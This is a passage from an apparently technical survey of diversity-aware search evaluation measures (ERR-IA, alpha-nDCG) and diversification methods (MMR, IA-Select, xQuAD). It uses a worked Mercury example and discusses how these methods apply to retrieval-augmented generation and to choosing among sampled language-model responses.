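*Intent-aware expected reciprocal rank* (ERR-IA), which TREC later adopted, deals with both weaknesses. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) explains that the underlying measure, ERR, discounts a result according to how likely the earlier ones are to have satisfied the user already. ERR-IA calculates this for each intent separately and averages the results, weighted by intent share:

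$$\text{ERR-IA} = \sum_{t} w_t \sum_{k} \frac{1}{k}\, s_{k,t} \prod_{j<k}(1 - s_{j,t})$$

Here w_t is the share of intent t, and s_{k,t} is the chance that result k satisfies a user with that intent. Without the factor 1/k, the inner sum is the chance that at least one result satisfies the user. ERR-IA is therefore the share of satisfied users from the Mercury example, with less credit for users who have to read further.

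The chances usually come from assessors' grades. A page with grade g on a scale up to g_max gets (2^g − 1)/2^{g_max}, so the top grade on a scale from 0 to 4 gives a 94% chance. On a yes-or-no scale, a "yes" gives 50%. A second page on the same intent then counts half as much as the first, before the discount for rank, as in α-nDCG with α = 0.5. ERR-IA's advantage therefore depends on graded judgments.

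Amigó and colleagues found that ERR-IA was the only existing measure to meet all five of their conditions on diversity. But Golbus, Aslam and Clarke (2013), in *Increasing evaluation sensitivity to diversity*, note that intent-weighted measures like ERR-IA tend to favour systems that do well on the most common intents, which can leave people with rare intents unserved.

ERR-IA also responds less to diversity than α-nDCG does. In *Analysis of Various Evaluation Measures for Diversity*, Chandar and Carterette generated artificial rankings and independently varied the number of relevant pages and the number of intents covered. The level of diversity explained 52% of the variation in α-nDCG and 29% in ERR-IA. A further test also varied how early the list reached its full coverage, which explained 29% of the variation in ERR-IA and 16% in α-nDCG.

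Relevance and diversity don't vary independently in real systems. None of the 48 rankings from TREC 2009 that Chandar and Carterette examined combined many relevant pages with low diversity, or few relevant pages with high diversity. In an experiment that Golbus and colleagues recount, applying the best diversification methods to a good ranking raised its α-nDCG over 100 results from about 0.35 to 0.45, but removing the irrelevant pages instead raised it to almost 0.6. A search engine's high α-nDCG score may therefore mostly reflect good ordinary search. This matters less for language models if nearly every response addresses a plausible meaning of the request, because there is then little irrelevant material to remove.

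### Do people prefer the rankings that score higher?

Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, compared scores with people's choices between 79 pairs of rankings from TREC 2009. They matched the pairs so that both rankings had the same number of relevant pages in the top ten. In a pilot, they showed people only the ambiguous query and asked which ranking was better, but people couldn't reliably judge a ranking for several meanings at once. In the main study, each of 296 online workers instead imagined having one particular intent, and the researchers combined the votes across intents.

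The workers favoured the ranking with the higher α-nDCG in 64% of pairs and the other in 31%, with ties in the rest. For plain intent recall, the figures were 69% and 26%. With fewer than 80 pairs, the difference between the two measures means little, but there is no evidence in the study that discounting repeats and lower ranks predicts people's choices better than counting the intents. Duplicates also didn't seem to bother the workers much. Of the 1,307 comments the researchers sorted by the reason given, only 11 mentioned duplication.

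A larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Diversified Search Evaluation Measures That Align with User Perception*, Sakai and Zeng (2020) had 15 students compare 1,127 pairs of result pages from the Japanese part of NTCIR's task. For each pair, the students chose the page that was more relevant to the query, and the page that would satisfy more of the people who typed it. Using the cases in which a student chose the same page both times, Sakai and Zeng calculated how often the students agreed with each of 21 measures, which did not include α-nDCG.

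| Measure or person | Average agreement with the students |
|---|---|
| Best student | 77.2% |
| D♯-nDCG | 74.8% |
| Intent recall | 73.3% |
| Median student | 71.1% |
| ERR-IA | 69.7% |

D♯-nDCG averages intent recall with a version of nDCG in which a page's gain is the sum of its relevance to each intent, weighted by the intent's share. It agreed best with the students, although it doesn't discount repeats. ERR-IA came second to last of the 21, although it meets all of Amigó and colleagues' conditions on diversity. Sakai and Zeng's explanation is that ERR-IA suits users who need one particular page, because it depends little on how much relevant information a list contains. Amigó and colleagues' own measure, designed to meet all ten conditions, reached 73.1% at best, about the same as intent recall.

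The students had to guess what other people would want, which is close to the task that people couldn't do reliably in the earlier pilot. Their choices on the two questions also had a correlation of 0.90, so they may not have treated diversity as separate from relevance. Both studies concern lists of links, where skipping a duplicate takes a second. Finding out that a long response repeats the previous one takes more reading, so people may mind repetition more in a language model's responses.

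### The thin-overview problem

In the Mercury example, α-nDCG works well as long as each response covers a single meaning. Without E, the brief overview, and with α set to 0.5, the order A, B, C has gains of 1, 0.5 and 1. After the discount for rank, these total 1.82, compared with 2.13 for the ideal order A, C, D. The repetitive set {A, B, C} therefore scores 0.85, and {A, C, D} scores 1.00.

Suppose that E is added to the pool and an assessor counts it as covering all three meanings. E earns 3 in first place, and the ideal order becomes E, A, C, with a total of 3.57. The score of {A, C, D} drops to 0.60, although its responses have not changed. The table compares four sets. ERR-IA uses the chances and intent shares from the original example, and the last column again treats the chances as independent.

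| Responses, in order | α-nDCG without E in the pool | α-nDCG with E in the pool | ERR-IA | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 85.0% |
| E, A, C | – | 1.00 | 0.58 | 81.4% |
| A, B, C | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 73.5% |
| A, B, E | – | 0.68 | 0.54 | 69.7% |

With E in the pool, α-nDCG ranks {A, B, E}, the set that satisfies the fewest users, above the set that satisfies the most. Changing α wouldn't fix this, since even at α = 1, where repeats get no credit, {A, C, D} scores only 0.71. The cause is the yes-or-no judgment, which gives one sentence about the metal the same credit as a full explanation.

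The problem is worse if the pool contains three such overviews. Together they earn gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.75, which no other set can match, so they get a perfect score even if all three satisfy the same 40% of users and the other 60% get nothing they want.

ERR-IA puts the four sets in the right order, but only because it uses the actual chances that each response satisfies each group. With yes-or-no judgments it would give E, A, C 0.59 and A, C, D 0.36. Graded judgments also help α-nDCG, but with them the greedy procedure can fail to find the ideal ranking. If each response earns its chance of satisfying each group instead of 1, E starts with 1.2 and A with 0.9. The greedy procedure therefore picks E first, and its supposedly ideal ranking totals 1.68, less than the 1.80 of A, C, D, the set it is meant to judge.

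Search researchers could largely ignore this problem for ambiguous queries because their pages were fixed. TREC participants could choose among the pages in ClueWeb09 but couldn't rewrite them, and few pages deal with both a newspaper in New Jersey and a radio programme in Minnesota. For faceted queries, the problem already existed in a milder form. Golbus and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia search for "led zeppelin", where any relevant article probably touches on several intents, so almost any ranking looks diverse.

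A language model, by contrast, can write a response that mentions every intent in a sentence each. Clarke and colleagues describe evaluation measures as functions for systems to optimise, so developers might plausibly train a model to score well on α-nDCG, which would reward it for writing such responses. One safeguard is to count an intent as covered only if a user who has it would need nothing more. Under that rule {A, C, D} regains its perfect score, but E earns nothing, even for the 40% of users it does satisfy. Grading how well each response serves each intent avoids both errors but requires more careful judging.

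### Rank and the ideal ranking for generated responses

The discount for rank assumes that people read from the top down, as they do when they request responses one after another, for example by pressing a button to try again. The assumption fails for responses shown side by side, and independent samples have no meaningful order. Without E in the pool, a set scores 0.85 if the model happens to produce A, B, C, but 0.88 if it produces A, C, B. A researcher evaluating sets can average the score over all orders or drop the discount. Dropping it gives 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83.

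Rank also reflects effort poorly when responses differ in length. Reading a two-page response and then a two-sentence one takes much longer than reading only the two-sentence one when it comes first, but α-nDCG uses the same divisors for both orders. Amigó and colleagues' own measure, which builds on an older one called rank-biased precision, subtracts the same penalty for every result. A version for generated responses could make the penalty depend on length.

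The ideal ranking is harder to define for a language model. In a test collection, it is the best order of the pages that assessors have judged. A language model has no such collection, only an enormous number of responses it could have written. If a researcher builds the ideal from the responses the model actually produced, and all three are about the planet, their existing order is already the best one. The set then scores a perfect 1.00 even though it misses two of the three meanings.

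Pooling the responses of several models avoids this, but each model's score then depends on which others take part. For example, a single new response lowered the score of {A, C, D} from 1.00 to 0.60. The order of the models on any one request stays the same, because all their totals are divided by the same number. But their order by average score over many requests can change, because a new response can lower the scores on some requests and not others.

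Dividing by a fixed ideal would make the score more stable. For three equally weighted meanings, a researcher could divide by the total for three imaginary responses that each cover every meaning, which is 4.32 at α = 0.5. The score would then not depend on what any model wrote, but {A, C, D} would get only 0.49, because it is compared with responses that each satisfy every user. Reporting the share of satisfied users needs no ideal ranking, since 85% means the same whatever other responses exist. Clarke and colleagues also allow researchers to skip the final division, and cite a study of web search in which the undivided totals matched user satisfaction better than nDCG did.

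## Maximal marginal relevance and the trade-off between relevance and redundancy

α-nDCG, a measure that discounts repetition, requires judgments of which intents each item covers. A search engine has no such judgments when it chooses its results, but it can compare the texts with one another. *Implicit diversification* means choosing items that differ from one another, without naming the intents behind the request. *Explicit diversification* means naming the intents first and then choosing items to cover them.

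The best-known implicit method is *maximal marginal relevance* (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed for search results and for summaries made of extracted sentences. MMR builds a list one item at a time. At each step it picks the item d with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\text{Sim}_1(d,q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{d_j \in S}\text{Sim}_2(d,d_j)$$

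Here q is the query, S is the set of items already picked, Sim₁ estimates relevance to the query and Sim₂ measures the similarity of two items. The penalty depends only on the most similar item in S, so a copy of one item in S gets the full penalty even if it is unlike all the others. At λ = 1 the rule gives the ordinary ranking by relevance, and at λ = 0 it selects items only by their dissimilarity to those in S.

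Goldstein and Carbonell's longer paper, *Summarization*, describes a reporter who searches a news archive for airline disasters and gets more than 30 documents in a row about the crash of TWA 800. All are relevant, but they become less and less useful. Ideally, a system would measure how much new and relevant information each document adds. Goldstein and Carbonell knew of no way to do this directly, so MMR measures relevance and novelty separately and combines them.

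Carbonell and Goldstein tried maximal marginal relevance (MMR) on a search for Brazil's external debt. The ordinary ranking had the same article in eighth and ninth place. At λ = 0.7 the second copy dropped to nineteenth out of 20. At λ = 0.3 an article that had been last rose to ninth. In a pilot with five undergraduates, four chose MMR over the ordinary ranking for a final search task. The fifth preferred the ordinary ranking because it grouped similar stories. Carbonell and Goldstein suggest starting with a λ of about 0.3 to survey a subject, then rewording the query and searching again at about 0.7.

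### MMR on the Mercury example

Suppose the system has the correct expected relevance for responses A to E (0.45, 0.45, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.40) but mistakenly assigns 0.05 instead of 0 to F, which is about outboard motors. A and B have a similarity of 0.95. The overview, E, has a similarity of 0.5 to each of A to D, and F has a similarity of 0 to everything. All other pairs have a similarity of 0.2. A and B tie for first place, and we choose A. The table shows the scores for second place and the resulting sets.

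| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: near copy of A | 0.170 | 0.030 | −0.110 | −0.250 |
| C: the metal | 0.152 | 0.108 | 0.064 | 0.020 |
| D: the god | 0.088 | 0.052 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| E: overview | 0.220 | 0.130 | 0.040 | −0.050 |
| F: outboard motors | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| First three picks | A, E, B | A, E, F | A, C, E | A, F, C |
| Users satisfied | 69.7% | 67.0% | 81.4% | 69.0% |

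At λ = 0.8 the rule picks the same set as the probability ranking principle. At λ = 0.6 it does much better, but at λ = 0.5 it puts F, which nobody wanted, in second place. This happens because C loses 0.1 for its slight resemblance to A, while F has no penalty because it doesn't resemble any other response. Even if F's relevance were corrected to 0, it would still be in the set. C would take second place, and F would take third with a score of 0, ahead of D at −0.02.

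Only values of λ between about 0.59 and 0.65 give a better set than the ordinary ranking, and no value gives {A, C, D}, which satisfies 85%. The exact range depends on invented numbers, but the sensitivity to λ is a real problem because a designer who doesn't know the intents can't tell which value is right for a given request.

Carbonell and Goldstein apply MMR only to documents above a relevance threshold. A threshold of 0.1 would remove F, and MMR with λ = 0.5 would then pick A, C and D. So MMR can find the best set here if another step first removes the irrelevant items.

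### Subtopic retrieval

In *Beyond Independent Relevance*, Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003) tested rules of this kind on *subtopic retrieval*, the task of finding documents that together cover as many subtopics of a query as possible. They used 20 topics from TREC and about 210,000 articles from the *Financial Times*. The topics are faceted requests, with 20 subtopics each on average. For the topic on applications of robotics, TREC's assessors had found 35, including spot welding and inventory control.

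Some topics are harder to cover than others, so Zhai and colleagues compare each ranking with the best possible one. Their *subtopic precision* at recall level r is

$$\text{S-precision}(r) = \frac{\text{fewest results that can reach recall } r}{\text{results this ranking needs to reach recall } r}$$

Without E, for example, the order A, B, C, D needs four responses to cover all three meanings of Mercury. The best order needs only three, so this one has a subtopic precision of 3/4, or 0.75, at full recall.

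Zhai and colleagues derive their rule from costs. A relevant, new document costs the user nothing, a relevant but redundant one costs c₂, and an irrelevant one costs c₃. The expected cost of a document is therefore

$$c_2\,P(\text{rel})\,(1-P(\text{new})) + c_3\,(1-P(\text{rel}))$$

Writing ρ for c₃/c₂, the document with the lowest expected cost is the one with the highest value of

$$P(\text{rel})\,\bigl(\rho - 1 + P(\text{new})\bigr)$$

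They estimate P(new) by treating a document's words as a mixture of words typical of the earlier documents and words typical of general English, and counting the share from general English as new. This novelty measure worked best of the six they compared.

Unlike MMR, the rule multiplies relevance by novelty, so a document with no chance of being relevant scores zero however new it is. If we use one minus the greatest similarity as P(new) in the Mercury example, the rule with ρ = 1 picks A, E and C, which satisfy 81.4% of users. F isn't in the set for any ρ of 1 or more.

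When the pool contained only relevant documents, the rule improved on the relevance ranking at all but the lowest levels of recall. It helped little with the real task, which is to rank a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents.

| Method | Average subtopic precision |
|---|---|
| Relevance ranking | 0.332 |
| Rule with ρ = 1.5 (novelty counts for more) | 0.305 |
| Rule with ρ = 5 (relevance counts for more) | 0.339 |
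| Relevance ranking with feedback | 0.344 |
| Separate search for each known subtopic | 0.416 |

Pseudo-relevance feedback, which doesn't compare results with one another, did slightly better than the best version of the rule. Zhai and colleagues suspected that the rule was moving irrelevant documents up, because relevant documents resemble one another more than they resemble irrelevant ones. Further tests supported this. With ρ = 5, the rule ordered the relevant documents better than the relevance ranking did, but irrelevant documents harmed its list more.

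The method in the last row of the table had TREC's descriptions of the subtopics, which a real system wouldn't have, and its coverage was still far from perfect.

Zhai and colleagues also point out that all these rules assess relevance and novelty separately. A document that repeats a relevant page and adds a lot of new but irrelevant text can score well on both. A language model could easily produce such a response by repeating an earlier answer and padding it with digressions.

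### Dissimilarity and coverage in web search

Later tests on web queries found equally small effects. *Sparse Spatial Selection for Novelty-based Search Result Diversification* (Gil-Costa, Santos and colleagues, 2011) applied MMR to the top 100 results of two scoring formulas, BM25 and DPH, and chose λ using separate training queries. The table shows α-nDCG over the first 20 results.

| Queries | BM25 | BM25 with MMR | DPH | DPH with MMR |
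|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Web Track 2009 | 0.229 | 0.237 | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| TREC Web Track 2010 | 0.235 | 0.238 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| Zhai and colleagues' 20 topics | 0.470 | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.484 |

MMR slightly improved the weaker ranking on all three sets of queries, but it made the stronger one worse on both sets of web queries. *On the Additivity and Weak Baselines for Search Result Diversification Research* (Akcay, Altingovde and colleagues, 2017) recounts a broader study of rankings submitted to TREC from 2009 to 2011, in which implicit methods rarely or never produced a statistically significant improvement, even on the weakest rankings.

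One possible explanation is that MMR compares pages by their wording, and two pages can use different words but serve the same intent. Santos and colleagues tested this by giving MMR lists of intents and having it compare pages by how well they served each intent, but this produced no consistent improvement. With the same lists, choosing pages for coverage consistently worked better than choosing them for novelty.

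In a simulation, Santos and colleagues found that ranking by novelty doesn't favor pages that cover several intents. For example, after a page about the planet Mercury, a page about the metal and a page about both the metal and the god may be equally unlike the first. MMR then gives no preference to the page about both, although it serves more people. Santos and colleagues did find novelty useful for breaking ties between pages with similar coverage. IA-Select and xQuAD, which choose results intent by intent, combine coverage and novelty.

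### Passages retrieved for language models

Many systems now use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means they search a collection of documents and put the best few passages into a language model's prompt before it answers. Repetitive passages waste space in the prompt. The widely used software frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex offer MMR as an option, but earlier studies disagreed about whether it helps. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding the Right Balance* that this depends mainly on how repetitive the candidate passages are.

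These systems compare texts through *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in space, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.

The *Vendi score* turns the similarities within a set of n items into an effective number of distinct items. It arranges them in a matrix K, takes the eigenvalues μ₁, …, μₙ of K/n, which add up to 1, and calculates

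$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i \ln \mu_i\Bigr)$$

The result is 1 for n identical items and n for n items that have a similarity of 0 to each other. In the Mercury example, A and B score 1.12, while A and C score 1.96. A simpler measure of spread is the average distance between pairs of items.

Brouillette and colleagues' main test uses 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs two paragraphs from different articles. For each question, every method picked five passages from the same pool of roughly 100, so any difference comes from the selection. Coverage is the share of the needed paragraphs in the pool that a method picked. The language model Qwen3.8-27B then answered the questions from the selected passages. The table gives results for clean pools, with no added repetition. *Maxmin* maximises spread and ignores the question.

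| Selection | Vendi score | Coverage | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most similar to the question | 3.08 | 78.7% | 50.8% |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 3.16 | 78.0% | 50.3% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 3.38 | 72.8% | 47.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 3.73 | 58.6% | 41.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.3 | 4.00 | 48.1% | 36.4% |
| Maxmin | 3.85 | 45.7% | 36.0% |

The two selections with the most spread had the lowest coverage and the fewest right answers. Brouillette and colleagues suggest that the passages a question needs lie close together near the question in the embedding space, so moving away from that area replaces them with loosely related ones.

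One question needed the articles "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Picking the passages most similar to the question produced five lists of birthday honours from different years and missed "George V". MMR with λ = 0.5 avoided the repetition but also missed "George V", and picked Edward VII, George Champagne and Julius Meinl V instead. In the Mercury example, too, a more varied set is less useful. {A, C, F} has a Vendi score of 2.96 and satisfies 69% of users, while {A, C, D} has a slightly lower score of 2.89 and satisfies 85%.

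### When repetition makes diversification worthwhile

Brouillette and colleagues made the pools redundant by adding copies of passages with the sentences reordered, then cutting each pool back to its original size. They counted each copy as the same evidence as its source. Half the copies came from the needed paragraphs. This made the test deliberately harsh, because copies of one needed paragraph can crowd out the other.

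| Copies added, as a share of the pool | Most similar passages | MMR, λ = 0.7 | Rule for when to diversify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 10% | 71.1% | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| 25% | 54.5% | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 52.6% | 74.6% | 74.3% |

The percentages show coverage. MMR began to help once somewhere between 0.12% and 0.30% of the pairs in a pool had a similarity above 0.95, or only about 6 to 15 pairs in a pool of 100 passages. Answer accuracy followed the same pattern. With the most copies in the pool, Qwen3.8-27B answered 47.8% of questions exactly right from MMR's passages and 41.7% from the passages most similar to the question.

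Repetition also arises when software cuts documents into overlapping pieces, as many retrieval systems do. Brouillette and colleagues cut passages into 60-word pieces, with up to 75% overlap between neighbours. On HotpotQA the effect was much smaller than with the copies. At the highest overlap, coverage was 75.0% for the most similar passages and 76.6% for MMR with a tuned λ. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four paragraphs, the figures were 73.2% and 85.0%. These figures may overstate coverage, because any piece of a needed paragraph counted as covering it, even if the piece didn't contain the answer.

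For the last column of the table, the system first takes the k passages most similar to the question and calculates their Vendi score. If the score is lower than the number of separate pieces of evidence the question needs, which is two for HotpotQA, the system uses MMR with λ = 0.7 instead. It switched to MMR for fewer than 1% of questions in the clean pools and for 93% of questions in the most redundant pools. It never switches to MMR when a question needs only one piece of evidence, because the Vendi score can't be below 1.

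Applying the rule doesn't require knowing which passages are relevant, only how much evidence the question requires. Brouillette and colleagues took this number from the datasets' annotations and didn't test the rule with estimates. A better rule would help little on clean pools anyway. Even choosing the best tested method for each question, with the correct passages known, improved coverage for only 5.8% of questions.

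They also tested a method of their own, RNG-Score, which penalises a passage when a more relevant one lies close to it. With its setting tuned for each level of repetition, it covered about as much as picking the most similar passages did on clean pools. On pools with the most copies, its coverage was only about 65%, well behind MMR. However, it was safer for someone who doesn't know how repetitive a pool is, because its worst setting lowered coverage by 3.9 percentage points compared with picking the most similar passages, while MMR's worst lowered it by 30.6.

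### Choosing among sampled responses

A developer could sample N responses to a request, compute their embeddings and show the user k whose embeddings are far apart. Brouillette and colleagues studied retrieved passages and excluded open-ended tasks in which variety is valuable for its own sake, so their results apply to this procedure only by inference.

A pool of sampled responses probably resembles the redundant pools more than the clean ones. If half of a model's responses to "Tell me about Mercury" are about the planet, 100 samples contain about 50 accounts of it, many of them nearly alike. Picking the three with the highest expected relevance would probably give three accounts of the planet, so some diversification should help. But diversification can only select from what is in the pool, so if all 100 responses are about the planet, even the three least similar ones will be too.

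Large pools are also more likely to contain outliers. If 1% of a model's responses are incoherent or off topic, a pool of 10 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one of them, and a pool of 100 has about a 63% chance. A method that maximises distance tends to pick these responses, as MMR picked F, so sampling more responses could make the chosen set worse.

Filtering out bad responses first is difficult because a threshold on expected relevance can also remove good responses to unlikely intents. The threshold that removed F from the Mercury example would also remove a perfect response for an intent with a 5% share, since its expected relevance is only 0.05. A better filter would check whether a response serves at least one plausible intent well, but this requires some idea of what the intents are, and implicit methods are meant to work without that knowledge.

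Embedding distance may also miss the differences that matter to users. Two responses that give opposite advice about caring for an ageing parent may have similar embeddings, because they share most of their subject and vocabulary. A plain account of the planet and a humorous one may be further apart, although most people who ask about it would be happy with either. How often this happens depends on the embedding model. A developer can check by asking people with different intents which responses satisfy them, and comparing their answers with the embedding distances.

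The rule for when to diversify would also need to change. Its threshold is the number of pieces of evidence that one question needs. Someone who asks about Mercury usually needs only one good response, so the threshold would be 1 and the rule would never diversify. Counting the three meanings instead gives a threshold of 3, but then even {A, C, D}, which scores 2.89, would count as too repetitive. The threshold would have to be between 1 and 3, and finding a good value would take requests whose intents are already known.

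Removing near copies before choosing is a more cautious use of embeddings. It would drop B from the Mercury pool without rewarding F for being unusual. Choosing among C, D, E and F would still depend on what users want, which the distances between responses don't measure.

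## IA-Select and xQuAD, which choose results intent by intent

Explicit diversification starts from what users want instead of from how items differ. It needs a list of intents, the share of users with each one, and an estimate of how well each item serves each intent. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, combine these into a single objective: choose the k results that give a random user the best chance of finding at least one useful result. For a query q and a set of results S, that chance is

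$$P(S\mid q)=\sum_c P(c\mid q)\Bigl(1-\prod_{d\in S}\bigl(1-V(d\mid q,c)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here P(c | q) is the share of users with intent c, and V(d | q, c) is the chance that document d satisfies a user with that intent. The product is the chance that every document in the set fails to satisfy that user. We used this formula to calculate the share of satisfied users in the Mercury example.

The goal of finding at least one relevant result comes from Chen and Karger, whose method has no list of intents. It estimates which words are typical of relevant documents and which of irrelevant ones. After each pick, it treats the chosen document as an example of an irrelevant one. A second page about the planet then looks less relevant, because it has many of the same words as the first. Agrawal and colleagues name the intents instead of relying on this indirect effect, so a designer can see and correct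 each intent's share.

"Diversifying Search Results" takes its intents from the categories of the Open Directory Project, a large catalogue of websites sorted by subject. One program estimates how likely each category is for a query. Another estimates how likely each page is to belong to a category. That second estimate, multiplied by the search engine's relevance score, gives V.

### Greedy steps on the Mercury example

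The algorithm, *IA-Select* (for "intent-aware"), starts by giving each intent a weight equal to its share. For each item, it multiplies the chance of satisfying each intent by that intent's weight, and the sum is the item's score. It picks the item with the highest score, then multiplies each intent's weight by the chance that this item doesn't satisfy that intent. The table shows the weights before each pick and the resulting scores.

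| Pick | Planet | Metal | God | A | B | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.400 | A |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.045 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.220 | C |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 | – | 0.045 | – | 0.160 | 0.124 | D |

A and B tie for the first pick, and we choose A. It satisfies 90% of planet users, so the planet's weight drops from 0.50 to 0.05 and B would now add little. After the third pick, the weights are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.04. They add up to 0.15, the share of users still unsatisfied, so {A, C, D} satisfies 85%. F, which is about outboard motors, scores zero at every step, whereas maximal marginal relevance (MMR) needed a separate relevance threshold to exclude it.

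IA-Select aims to satisfy as many users as possible, even if that leaves some intents uncovered. Suppose the pool didn't contain E, the shares were 70%, 20% and 10%, and A and B each satisfied only 60% of planet users. After A, the method would choose B (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.168) over C (0.16), and with three places it would leave out the god. By its calculation, {A, B, C} satisfies 74.8% of users and {A, C, D} only 66%.

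That calculation again treats A and B as independent. If B only repeats A, {A, B, C} actually satisfies 58%, and leaving out the god was a mistake. The formula doesn't account for this because it includes only the chance that each document satisfies each intent, not whether two documents leave the same people unsatisfied.

### Why greedy choice works

Finding the best set of documents is NP-hard because it includes a known NP-hard problem, *maximum coverage*, as a special case. In maximum coverage, the task is to choose k groups from a collection of overlapping groups so that together they contain as many different elements as possible. The two problems are the same when every document either fully satisfies an intent or doesn't satisfy it at all, and all intents are equally common. Each document is then a group whose elements are the intents it satisfies.

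Greedy choice still does well because the objective is *submodular*, meaning that an item never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets. In the Mercury example, the overview E satisfies 40% of users on its own. It adds 22 percentage points to {A}, 12.4 to {A, C} and 6 to {A, C, D}, because each larger set leaves fewer unsatisfied users for E to reach.

Agrawal and colleagues take their guarantee from a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. The argument runs as follows:

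1. Call the score of the best possible set of k items OPT. Adding all k of those items to the set chosen so far would bring its score to at least OPT, since an extra item never lowers the score.
2. By submodularity, the gains from adding the k items separately total at least as much as the gain from adding them together. At least one of them must therefore close 1/k or more of the remaining gap to OPT.
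3. The greedy pick gains at least as much as that item, so each pick leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap.

After k picks, the greedy set G therefore satisfies

$$P(G\mid q)\;\ge\;\Bigl(1-\bigl(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\bigr)^k\Bigr)\,\text{OPT}\;\ge\;\Bigl(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\Bigr)\,\text{OPT}$$

The guarantee is about 70% of the optimum for three picks and falls towards 63% as the number of picks grows. Santos and colleagues describe a later proof that no fast method can guarantee a better ratio for maximum coverage in general, unless P = NP.

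IA-Select always finds the best set if each document serves only one intent, but it can miss the best set when some documents serve several. For example, if the three meanings of Mercury were equally common, the overview, E, would score 0.40 and A only 0.30, so IA-Select would pick E first. It would then add A and either C or D, satisfying 74% of users, while {A, C, D} would satisfy 83%. The greedy set is well above the guaranteed minimum, but it leaves about one more user in eleven unsatisfied than {A, C, D} would.

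The guarantee holds for any values of V the designer enters, which Agrawal and colleagues consider an advantage because V is only an estimate. But the guarantee applies to the estimated score, so a set that reaches 63% of the best estimated score may satisfy far fewer than 63% of the users the best set would satisfy.

### Three tests against commercial search engines

Agrawal and colleagues used IA-Select to reorder the top 50 results of one commercial search engine and compared the new order with the results of three engines. Their main measure, NDCG-IA, calculates nDCG separately for each intent, then averages the scores, weighting each by its intent's share.

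In their first experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used about 900 queries that fit at least two categories. Assessors had already judged 85% of the documents, and the researchers gave the rest grades drawn at random from the overall distribution. IA-Select beat all three engines on NDCG-IA and on intent-aware versions of two other measures. But the researchers used the same estimated intent shares for both ranking and scoring, which gave IA-Select an advantage, and they say readers should take these results "with a grain of salt".

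The second experiment removed much of that advantage. For each of 200 queries, seven online workers were given the three categories that the classifier ranked as most likely, and chose the one they most associated with the query. They then rated how well the top five results from IA-Select and from one engine suited that category. The workers disagreed about the category for more than 70% of the queries. The researchers scored the results using intent shares calculated from the workers' choices, while IA-Select still used the classifier's estimates.

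| Results counted | Search engine | IA-Select |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.863 | 0.880 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.872 |
| 3 | 0.858 | 0.868 |
| 5 | 0.860 | 0.869 |

IA-Select's lead on NDCG-IA is consistent but small, and it is largest for the first two results. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the engines often showing two pages from the same site at the top. A simple limit on results per site might have produced part of the gain.

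The third experiment combined the workers' intent shares with the existing relevance judgments, and IA-Select again beat all three engines. The two later experiments show that its success didn't depend entirely on being scored with the same intent estimates it used to choose results. Both still took their list of categories from the classifier, so neither tested whether that list was right.

### xQuAD and suggested queries

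A fixed catalogue of subjects fits many queries badly. It can separate programming languages from islands, but it is unlikely to have separate categories for people who want to download Java and people who want a Java course. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2010), in *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*, represent each intent by a more specific query instead. Their method, *xQuAD* (for "explicit query aspect diversification"), picks the document with the highest value of

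$$(1-\lambda)\,P(d\mid q)+\lambda\sum_i P(q_i\mid q)\,P(d\mid q_i)\prod_{d_j\in S}\bigl(1-P(d_j\mid q_i)\bigr)$$

P(d | q) is the document's relevance to the original query, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the more specific queries. P(qᵢ | q) is the importance of qᵢ, and the product is the chance that none of the documents already picked satisfies qᵢ. Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary ranking, and setting it to 1 gives IA-Select's rule with queries in place of categories.

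Santos and colleagues took the specific queries from three commercial search engines, which the paper calls A, B and C. They collected the suggestions that drop down as a user types, about seven to nine per query, and the related searches that appear beside the results. They tested both kinds of query on the 50 queries of the TREC 2009 diversity task, reordering the top 1,000 pages from three scoring formulas. For comparison, they also ran xQuAD and a simulated IA-Select with TREC's official intents, which a real system wouldn't have. The table shows α-nDCG over the first ten results.

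| Method | BM25 | DPH | Hiemstra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.096 |
| IA-Select, official intents | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.086 |
| xQuAD, official intents | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.104 |
| xQuAD, suggestions from engine A | 0.186 | 0.222 | 0.123 |
| xQuAD, suggestions from engine B | 0.158 | 0.189 | 0.118 |
| xQuAD, suggestions from engine C | 0.184 | 0.236 | 0.127 |

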